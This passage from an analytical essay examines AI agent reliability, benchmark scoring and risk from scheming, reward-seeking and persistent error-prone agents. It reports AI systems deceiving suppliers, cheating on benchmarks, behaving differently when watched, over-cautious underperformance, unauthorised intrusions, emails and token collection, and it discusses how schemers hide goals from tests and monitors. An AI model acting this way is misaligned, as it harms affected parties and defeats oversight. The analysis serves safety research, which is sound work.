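where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. GPT-5's two figures imply that b is about 0.8. The same curve then gives GPT-5 a 10% chance on a task that takes a person about 34 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute.

Neither extrapolation is reliable. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Very low success rates are also hard to measure, since a model that solves a task 0.5% of the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from 3 minutes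 to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Newer models are nearly too capable for the tasks to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

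*Beyond pass@1* objects that the time-horizon research did not analyse how much results vary between runs. METR has since given one example, in which GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeds on about a third of them, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance of solving each mixed task, it solves half of all the tasks on one attempt, a third of them every time, and two-thirds at least once in many attempts. But "always fails" presumably means six failures in six attempts, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 39%. A more persistent agent might therefore solve some of those tasks.

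### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can "stay coherent" while running one simulated business for a year, whereas time horizons come from separate tasks. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate, stock a vending machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model can't restart after a mistake, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

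GPT-6 Astra leads the table with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

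The balance depends heavily on good prices as well as coherence, and all three models tested in September deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, kept goods it hadn't paid for. The score doesn't separate money made through deception from money made honestly.

A model can also score badly while behaving quite consistently. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. The Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) says that the model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. Its orders were all too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score seems due more to excessive caution than to a failure to stay on course.

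### What a 0.5% success rate can mean

An agent that succeeds in 0.5% of independent attempts scores close to zero on one attempt, and its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is negligible. Yet its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is 99.3%.

This assumes every task has the same 0.5% chance. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and very different agents can have the same average.

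| What lies behind an average of 0.5% | Tasks solved on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 0.5% chance | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| One task in ten has a 5% chance, and the rest are impossible | 0.5% | 10% |
| The agent always solves one task in 200, and the rest are impossible | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A low average score alone is weak evidence about the value of persistence, because more attempts don't help on an impossible task. Even results for each task may not show which tasks are impossible. GPT-5.2 failed all 20 attempts on 77 of the 507 business tasks, but an agent with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would also fail 20 times in a row about 90% of the time.

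Real attempts also depend on one another. If 1,000 attempts consist of ten different ideas, each repeated a hundred times with the same result, the chance of at least one success is about 5% instead of 99.3%. Some mistakes seem to recur in this way. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave agents three attempts per task. In one category, 11 of the 13 agents failed at least one of the three attempts on every task, and the paper reports that the failures recurred across attempts.

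### Success against budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done much of the official work on how repetition and budget affect cyber evaluations. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget per attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the larger budget, an attempt cost about $10 on average.

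Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As with Böhme and Falk's fuzzers, steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing resources. But a test that stops early can still miss much of what a model can do. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

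The token budget also changes time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the 80% horizon of the best models on narrow cyber tasks rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the limit goes from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. AISI had kept the lower limit partly because, without it, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. A low limit makes sense for comparing models but is poorly suited to finding out what an agent could eventually do.

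*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what models do with extra budget. The experiment let models submit up to 999 answers in one run, and one version told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it, so a good checker mattered here as well.

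Even with feedback, more than 85% of the failed runs on four of the five benchmarks ended before the budget ran out, because the software stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. A model can keep submitting answers without searching any further, which is another reason not to treat every attempt as independent.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when a fixed budget is spent on one long attempt or split across ten short ones. Splitting it raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On two software benchmarks and a mathematics one, the gain was only 3 to 6 points, and three of the newer models did worse on the mathematics. An attempt at a long task has to be long enough to make progress. Blind restarts are therefore a poor model of recent agents' main strength, which is continuing to work within a single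 run. The comparison held the total budget constant, so it doesn't show that ten full-length attempts would be useless.

A reasonable evaluation can easily hide rare successes. One definition counts a task as within a model's "reach" only if at least two of five attempts solve it, to exclude lucky results. An agent with a 0.5% success rate would meet that threshold in about one in 4,000 sets of five attempts. The definition is fine for tracking what models can do dependably, but it excludes the lucky results that matter when a single success is enough to cause harm.

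Frontier models can quickly go from rare to reliable success. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, which puts its true success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

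A model that can do the task doesn't need a thousand attempts, so reliability scores most underrate agents a little behind the frontier. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also leave some doubt, because even a dozen failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

### What the companies' thresholds ask for

AI companies publish frameworks that name capability thresholds, abilities that would require stronger safeguards. The three leading companies' 2025 frameworks differ in how much reliability they imply.

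OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its highest cyber threshold at a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Taken literally, "can" covers rare successes, although "many" requires more than one lucky find. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. That implies reliability, because an agent that fails 995 times in 1,000 isn't doing the job. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 based a threshold on whether a model helps enough with serious cyberattacks to add severe expected harm. Expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, so an unreliable model could cross this threshold if its users could make many attempts.

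None of these thresholds stated a success rate or a number of attempts, so the people running the tests had to decide what "can" means, partly by choosing a budget. The companies revise these frameworks often, and a future version could settle the question by stating both numbers.

### The case for scoring reliability

Reliability scores predict how useful an agent will be. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% horizon over the 50% one for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. A user who has to check 200 results to find a good one gains very little, unless the checking is automatic.

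Reliability also matters for the harms that would be hardest to reverse. Suppose a plan has 32 steps, the number in one of AISI's simulated attacks, and each step allows only one try. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the plan about 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% completes it about 72% of the time. If the first failure also alerts the defenders, the less reliable agent can't compensate by retrying. A score based on long, unbroken success measures this danger well.

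Measuring rare success is also expensive. An evaluator needs about 600 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that an agent's success rate on a task is below 0.5%. At $10 per attempt, that comes to $6,000 for one task and over $400,000 for the 71 narrow cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' data. Evaluators could reasonably reserve such long tests for the few tasks where a single success would do serious damage.

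### What else a test could report

Cost per success is one of the easier measures to add. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, proposed dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and 0.5% of attempts succeed, each success costs $2,000 on average. That figure is much more informative than a score near zero, because a reader can judge who could afford it. If no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can report only the amount spent.

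Some evaluators already publish the best of several runs. In an earlier AISI study, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens, and AISI also reported that the best single run reached 22. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) puts the cost of that run, which had a budget of 100 million tokens, at about $80. A best result means little without the number of runs, since more runs tend to produce a better one.

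*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions against treating a rare success as a forecast of what the next model will do reliably. Pass@k describes the current model and neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after further training.

Impossible tasks would show what an agent does when legitimate work can't succeed. ExploitGym contained some by accident, and they were probably among the tasks that kept agents searching in July. A deliberate test could include a known number of impossible tasks and record how many agents report the problem, keep trying within the rules, or break the rules. The closest measure may be HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark that counts how often agents take a tempting shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an average cheating rate of about 10% for Claude Fable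 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next lowest.

Those rates may not carry over to real work. In one HoneyBench environment, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when one added line stated that the environment measured agents' behaviour, while its predecessor's rate barely changed. The author calls these results very tentative, but they raise the same difficulty as the vending machine test, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

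The most serious omission is the damage that failed attempts do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that *τ-bench* suits reliability testing partly because its agents must follow explicit rules, such as refund policies. But a simple pass rate counts an agent that breaks a rule the same as one that gives up. AISI has started to measure conduct directly. In September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The simulations harmed nobody, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that should block such actions.

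Combining an agent's conduct with its success rate would show how much harm it does for each success. An agent that succeeds 0.5% of the time fails 199 times per success, on average. If one failure in 50 damages something, that is about four damaging failures per success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, with the same share of failures causing damage, has one damaging failure for every 200 successes.

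## What changes for risk arguments built on competent scheming

A schemer would do very well on an evaluation that counted damaging failures, because it would avoid them until it was ready to act. Many arguments about catastrophic risk assume such an agent, but scheming takes much more coherence than the agents in the recorded incidents have shown. Incoherence therefore makes scheming less likely. Anthropic makes a much bigger claim in its published risk reports, where it counts the lack of coherent goals as a reason to think the overall risk of sabotage is low.

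### What a schemer needs

*Scheming AIs* lists three requirements for scheming. A schemer has to know that it is a model in training, what the training rewards and roughly how the world works. It has to care about what happens after the current episode. And it has to behave well in training because it expects that doing so will give it, or other AIs, more power later.

An episode is the period over which training pushes a model to optimize results. Suppose a company trains a model to trade shares and rewards it each evening for that day's profit. A model that aims only for that day's reward has a goal that ends with the episode. But if its goal is to control the company's money in five years, and it trades honestly today so that the company will trust it with larger accounts, it is scheming. Carlsmith warns that the length of an episode isn't always obvious. If today's trades also affect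 next month's reward, training may push the model to plan at least a month ahead, even if the engineers call each day an episode.

| What the argument needs | How much coherence this takes | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| The model understands its situation | Little, because this is mostly knowledge and skill | One run |
| Its goal reaches beyond the episode | A lot, because the goal has to last | From training until it can act |
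| It behaves well in order to gain power later | A lot, because it has to hide the goal every time | Every test in that period |
| It takes power and keeps it | Enough to finish a long plan, along with great skill | As long as people resist |

Even muddled agents can largely meet the first requirement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that something would score them but were wrong about how.

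The second requirement is harder because training keeps changing the model. In the most common story, a schemer scores well so that training won't change its goals. Carlsmith compares the schemer to an engineer who wants to compose music but works for an employer who wants widgets. The employer has wired the engineer's brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to produce better widgets. The engineer makes excellent widgets, hoping the machine won't change their love of music.

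Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably. Training keeps adjusting a model even after it scores well, and a model's goals may not be separate from its skills. If both come from the same tangle of habits, improving the skills could change the goals too. Carlsmith thinks this kind of messiness is quite likely, and that scheming arguably requires especially high coherence.

Other versions of the argument for scheming depend less on a model's goals staying stable. A model might want AIs in general to have power, whatever their goals, so a change in its own goals would matter less. Or different models might end up with values similar enough that they would work for one another. Carlsmith considers several of these versions more speculative, or dependent on much more specific goals, but they mean that unstable goals don't rule out scheming.

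Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, an admittedly rough personal estimate that applies only to models that are already coherently goal-directed, aware of their situation and somewhat better than humans. Evidence of incoherence mainly changes the chance that a model meets these conditions, rather than the 25% itself. If half of advanced models met them, the overall probability would be 12.5%, and if a tenth did, it would be 2.5%.

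The third requirement concerns reliability. Suppose a model successfully hides its goal in 999 tests out of 1,000. Over 1,000 tests, it has a 63% chance of slipping at least once, and over 10,000 it slips ten times on average. A schemer needs to succeed every time (a high pass^k, in benchmark terms), whereas a searcher needs to succeed only once (a high pass@k). However, testers also have to recognise the slip, and if all models make careless errors, they may mistake a schemer's rare slip for one of those.

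### Low risk because of incoherence

In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged the risk very low, partly because it was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage.

Anthropic made the argument in more detail in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It concentrated on "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that could lead to catastrophic sabotage and that would motivate the model consistently across a wide range of ordinary use. Anthropic considered such goals very unlikely.

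Some of the evidence was Opus 4.6's unreliability. The model occasionally got dates wrong, ignored tools it could have used and accidentally deleted files, often in the kind of work it had been trained for most thoroughly. Anthropic thought that a model this error-prone would probably also make mistakes when hiding a goal, and that many tests and monitored conversations would expose them. In one test, researchers asked the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. It succeeded 18% of the time when monitors could see its reasoning.

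This is a good argument against a long, secret plan. If the plan required ten such successes in a row, an 18% success rate would give it about a 1 in 28 million chance. But if one success in ten attempts were enough, and failures didn't end the attempts, the chance would be 86%. So the same test result is very reassuring about a patient saboteur but hardly reassuring about a harm that needs to happen only once. Similarly, the deleted files are evidence that the model couldn't keep a secret for long, but also that it could cause an accident like the one at PocketOS.

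Anthropic's February threat model also includes models that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally, and "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". It discusses "context-dependent misalignment", in which a model adopts a dangerous goal in a few situations but doesn't pursue or hide it elsewhere. Anthropic admitted that its case against this possibility was weaker, and relied on monitoring and other safeguards to address the remaining risk.

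The reasoning is least convincing on overeager behaviour. Opus 4.6 had sent unauthorised emails and aggressively collected login tokens to finish its work. Anthropic attributed this to "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks" and judged such failures unlikely to contribute to any of the routes to catastrophe it was considering. The explanation is plausible, but five months later much the same goal led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face's servers. That attack was not a catastrophe, so Anthropic's judgement could still be right, but it gives little reason to rule out harmful incidents that fall short of catastrophe.

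Anthropic had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose. One of them misbehaved inconsistently across settings, and the company described it as having "a generic propensity towards misbehavior" more than a coherent goal. Anthropic took the difficulty of producing coherent misalignment as a good sign. It is a good sign about the risk of scheming, but it also suggests that when training goes wrong, the first result may well be an agent that misbehaves without a plan.

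METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

One incident had already happened in January 2026, when an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The discovery doesn't contradict METR's statement, which referred to public use, but it shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence when nobody has searched the records.

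Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The first main claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The report lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

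thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's detailed commentary, objects that the August threat model concentrates on intentional harm and excludes honest mistakes. It passes on an example from Nate Soares, a longtime writer on AI risk. An AI might be careless about launching other agents, and those agents might turn out to be misaligned, although the first one never was. The commentary also questions whether context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the context might be one in which the model stands to gain a great deal.

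Outside reviewers could do little to fill such gaps. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

### Persistent reward-seeking

A model can pursue something persistently without scheming. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward-seekers, which are models that act on their beliefs about what a grader will reward. A grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as an automatic test. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares the developers' aims, so developers can't tell them apart just by watching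 them.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

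Without any of these documents, the late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time. Believing that honesty would be rewarded changed its behaviour. This suggests that good behaviour in such a model may depend on what it expects a grader to reward, which is worrying for anyone who relies on tests of its honesty. In separate coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's style preferences more closely, while the balance between users' and developers' preferences changed little.

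These were unfinished versions of an old model, and OpenAI never released them in that form. The measurements can also be misleading when a model recognises the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one contrast between a grader and a user as a trap and sided with the user.

*Trait Hitchhiking* and *Physics of RL*, two studies of simplified training, suggest why reward-seeking might spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form:

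change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's attempts include guessing what the grader wants. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. The covariance between guessing and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so if training reinforces attempts in proportion to their reward, the habit's share of attempts rises from 50% to 60%, and then to 69% after another round. In the study's artificial example, a trait spread this way even though the reward function ignored it. A trait that never appeared in any attempt couldn't spread.

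The equation also applies to tenacity. If trying again after a failure tends to earn more reward, training will make retrying more common whether or not the model has a stable goal. Training could therefore make a model as persistent as a determined planner even if it has no plan.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training tasks are varied enough. Suppose training consists of a million attempts. If they are split evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 100,000 chances to earn reward. If they are split over 1,000 kinds, it has only 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader wants can help on every kind of task, so it has a million chances either way. Both results come from very simple models, so they explain how reward-seeking could spread but not how much of it real training produces.

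Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* places current models between the two extremes, describing their misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like "fitness-seeking", its name for motives centred on performing well in training and tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one kind of fitness-seeking, and considers it far from certain that such models will arise.

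A reward-seeker is coherent in that it wants the same kind of thing in every task and may pursue it with great skill, but nothing needs to connect one task to the next. In Carlsmith's example, no AI can take power for at least six months, so a model that cares only about reward within shorter episodes has no reason to help prepare a takeover. It would report another AI's preparations if doing so earned it more reward.

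The agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly fit this description, although a pure reward-seeker would have had no reason to give up its own chance of passing for the sake of the others, as some did. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a reward-seeker can be wrong about its grader, but set the problem aside because it isn't specific to reward-seeking and further training usually reduces it. That kind of mistake was a major cause of the damage in July.

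A capable enough reward-seeker might be dangerous without any such mistake. Højmark and colleagues note that, in the limit, it might try to seize control of the reward process. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* raises the similar question of whether a model trying to get a good score on a cybersecurity test would resist someone who was about to switch it off before it finished. The article also reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. July's agents were mostly in the first group. Nobody knows how much more capable they would have had to be to become rogue in pursuit of a test score.

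### Why scheming could still be the greater danger

An agent that searches poorly makes many failed attempts, and even a small risk of discovery on each one greatly reduces its chances of success. A competent schemer can study the defences and adapt to them, wait for a good opportunity, and hide its failures. Several copies might also coordinate. These abilities matter more for a permanent loss of control than for a single break-in, because the agent has to keep succeeding after people have started to resist.

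*Scheming AIs* also discusses what a schemer might do long before it could take power, such as deliberately weakening AI safety research so that later models were harder to control. Carlsmith compares this to software written to embezzle from a company without the supervisor noticing. A model that only pursued approval would be more like a programmer who writes buggy software that impresses a supervisor with no technical knowledge. A weak supervisor might miss either problem, but only the embezzler is working against the company on purpose.

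The best reason to keep scheming at the centre of arguments about extreme risk is that an error-prone agent's mistakes in safety research are less likely than a schemer's sabotage to consistently help an AI gain power. An error-prone agent may still produce bad safety research, and the damage could be serious.

However, a schemer's caution can also limit the damage. If people caught a schemer, they could study it and use it as a warning to others, so it might avoid all misbehaviour until it was extremely confident of success. Carlsmith thinks a model of roughly human ability might struggle to become that confident, particularly if people kept setting traps for it. Until then, a cautious schemer could do much less harm than a reckless agent that doesn't understand the danger of being caught.

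### Traces and the time it takes to respond

The main reassurance about noisy search is that people can stop it early, but this depends on how quickly they act. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious damage, and one of them sets off an alarm. If people stop the agent an hour later, it has time for about four more attempts and a 0.4% chance of doing serious damage. If they take a week to respond to the same alarm, it has time for 700 more attempts and a 50% chance.

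OpenAI's staff received a warning before July's attack and didn't stop the tests. Anthropic had a different version of the same weakness, because it had evidence of the January incident that nobody had examined. After finding the incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other cases of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about Anthropic's other stored runs, but the company found the January intrusion seven months after it happened, too late to prevent it.

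The August risk report seems to rely on someone noticing repeated attempts. In thezvi's summary of one of its arguments, a model would have to think about catastrophic harm so much before succeeding even once that someone would catch it. Thezvi is sceptical, partly because Anthropic didn't notice the earlier incidents until July's events prompted it to look. People may also not recognise a dangerous attempt, thezvi adds, if it resembles the minor misbehaviour they already tolerate.

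That last objection is especially serious for error-prone agents. A large number of traces helps defenders only if they can still tell which ones matter, and a company that sees a thousand harmless rule violations a week will probably stop investigating each one. A violation that does real damage will then be harder to stop because it resembles the harmless ones.

The reply therefore works well for harms that a fast search could complete before anyone responds, such as an intrusion or the destruction of data. It works less well for a permanent loss of control, which would presumably take longer and give people many more chances to intervene. For a searcher to cause that, people would have to fail repeatedly to stop it, or it would have to damage the systems they use to respond.

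### How neglected the threat is

Some work on AI risk already looks beyond schemers, and researchers and companies have covered most parts of this threat model. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper has a category for mistakes, though it puts them out of scope. Stix and colleagues allow for loss of control through a pure malfunction. Redwood Research has described how fitness-seeking might lead to human disempowerment and ways to reduce the risk, and Højmark and colleagues have measured reward-seeking directly.

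Taxonomies also have a category for harms that no single agent causes. *Risk Areas*, an online guide, defines structural risks as those involving several people, organisations or AI systems. The definition excludes any harm that changing one person's conduct, or one system's alignment or safeguards, would have prevented. July's attack involved hundreds of agents but doesn't fit well, because changing the training or safeguards of OpenAI's system might have prevented it.

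These categories tend to miss the combination of mistakes and persistence. Mistakes usually appear as isolated events, and persistence as a property of agents with dangerous goals. Anthropic's February threat model includes both, but on separate routes. In one, models "strategically and persistently" pursue dangerous goals, and in another, they make innocent mistakes. An agent that persists through hundreds of mistakes belongs partly to each route.

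Anthropic's attention to mistakes seems to have declined since then. In February, its summary of the threat said that a model might alter the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". The otherwise similar summary in its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview omits that phrase. By August, according to thezvi, honest mistakes no longer counted. A narrower definition is easier to test, which is a reasonable motive for the change, but it leaves a gap unless another part of the company's risk assessment covers accidents of the same severity.

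"Neglected" is therefore a fair description of how these risk assessments treat the combination of incoherence and tenacity, but it is too strong for the field as a whole. The word was probably fairer before July 2026. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the behaviour of persistent, confused agents has been among the best-documented problems in AI safety.

### What each threat calls for

| | Scheming | Reward-seeking | Error-filled search |
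|---|---|---|---|
| How it might show itself | Rarely, and perhaps only when the stakes are high | Behaviour that changes with beliefs about the grader | Many failed attempts and rule violations |
| What helps most | Evidence about the model's goals that doesn't depend on its behaviour | Graders that reward what developers actually want | Limits on attempts and permissions, and a fast response |
| What makes it worse | Trusting good behaviour in tests | Rewarding results that only look good | Impossible tasks, large budgets and unattended alarms |

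Some precautions help with all three. An agent that can't reach a company's backups can't delete them, whatever its reason for trying. Requiring human approval for irreversible actions helps guard against accidents and makes deliberate sabotage harder. These precautions are a sensible start for an organisation that doesn't know which kind of agent it has.

Tests of motives have to change more. Carlsmith suggests "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model reward for bad behaviour and see whether it accepts. A reward-seeker should reveal itself by accepting, because reward is its only goal. A schemer might decline, because developers don't know its goal and it may expect to gain more by waiting. An error-prone agent with no stable goal might accept on one run and refuse on the next, so developers would learn little about it from a single test.

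A remedy for one threat can make another worse. If developers penalise every visible rule violation in training, a careless agent may become more careful, but a reward-seeker may learn only that graders punish those particular violations. Carlsmith warns that naive training of this kind could also teach a model to be more strategic about revealing its goals. Recorded violations would fall in all these cases, so developers couldn't tell from the count alone whether they had removed the problem or hidden it. To find out, they would need to test the model in situations the training hadn't covered, and keep some evidence of misbehaviour out of training as a check.
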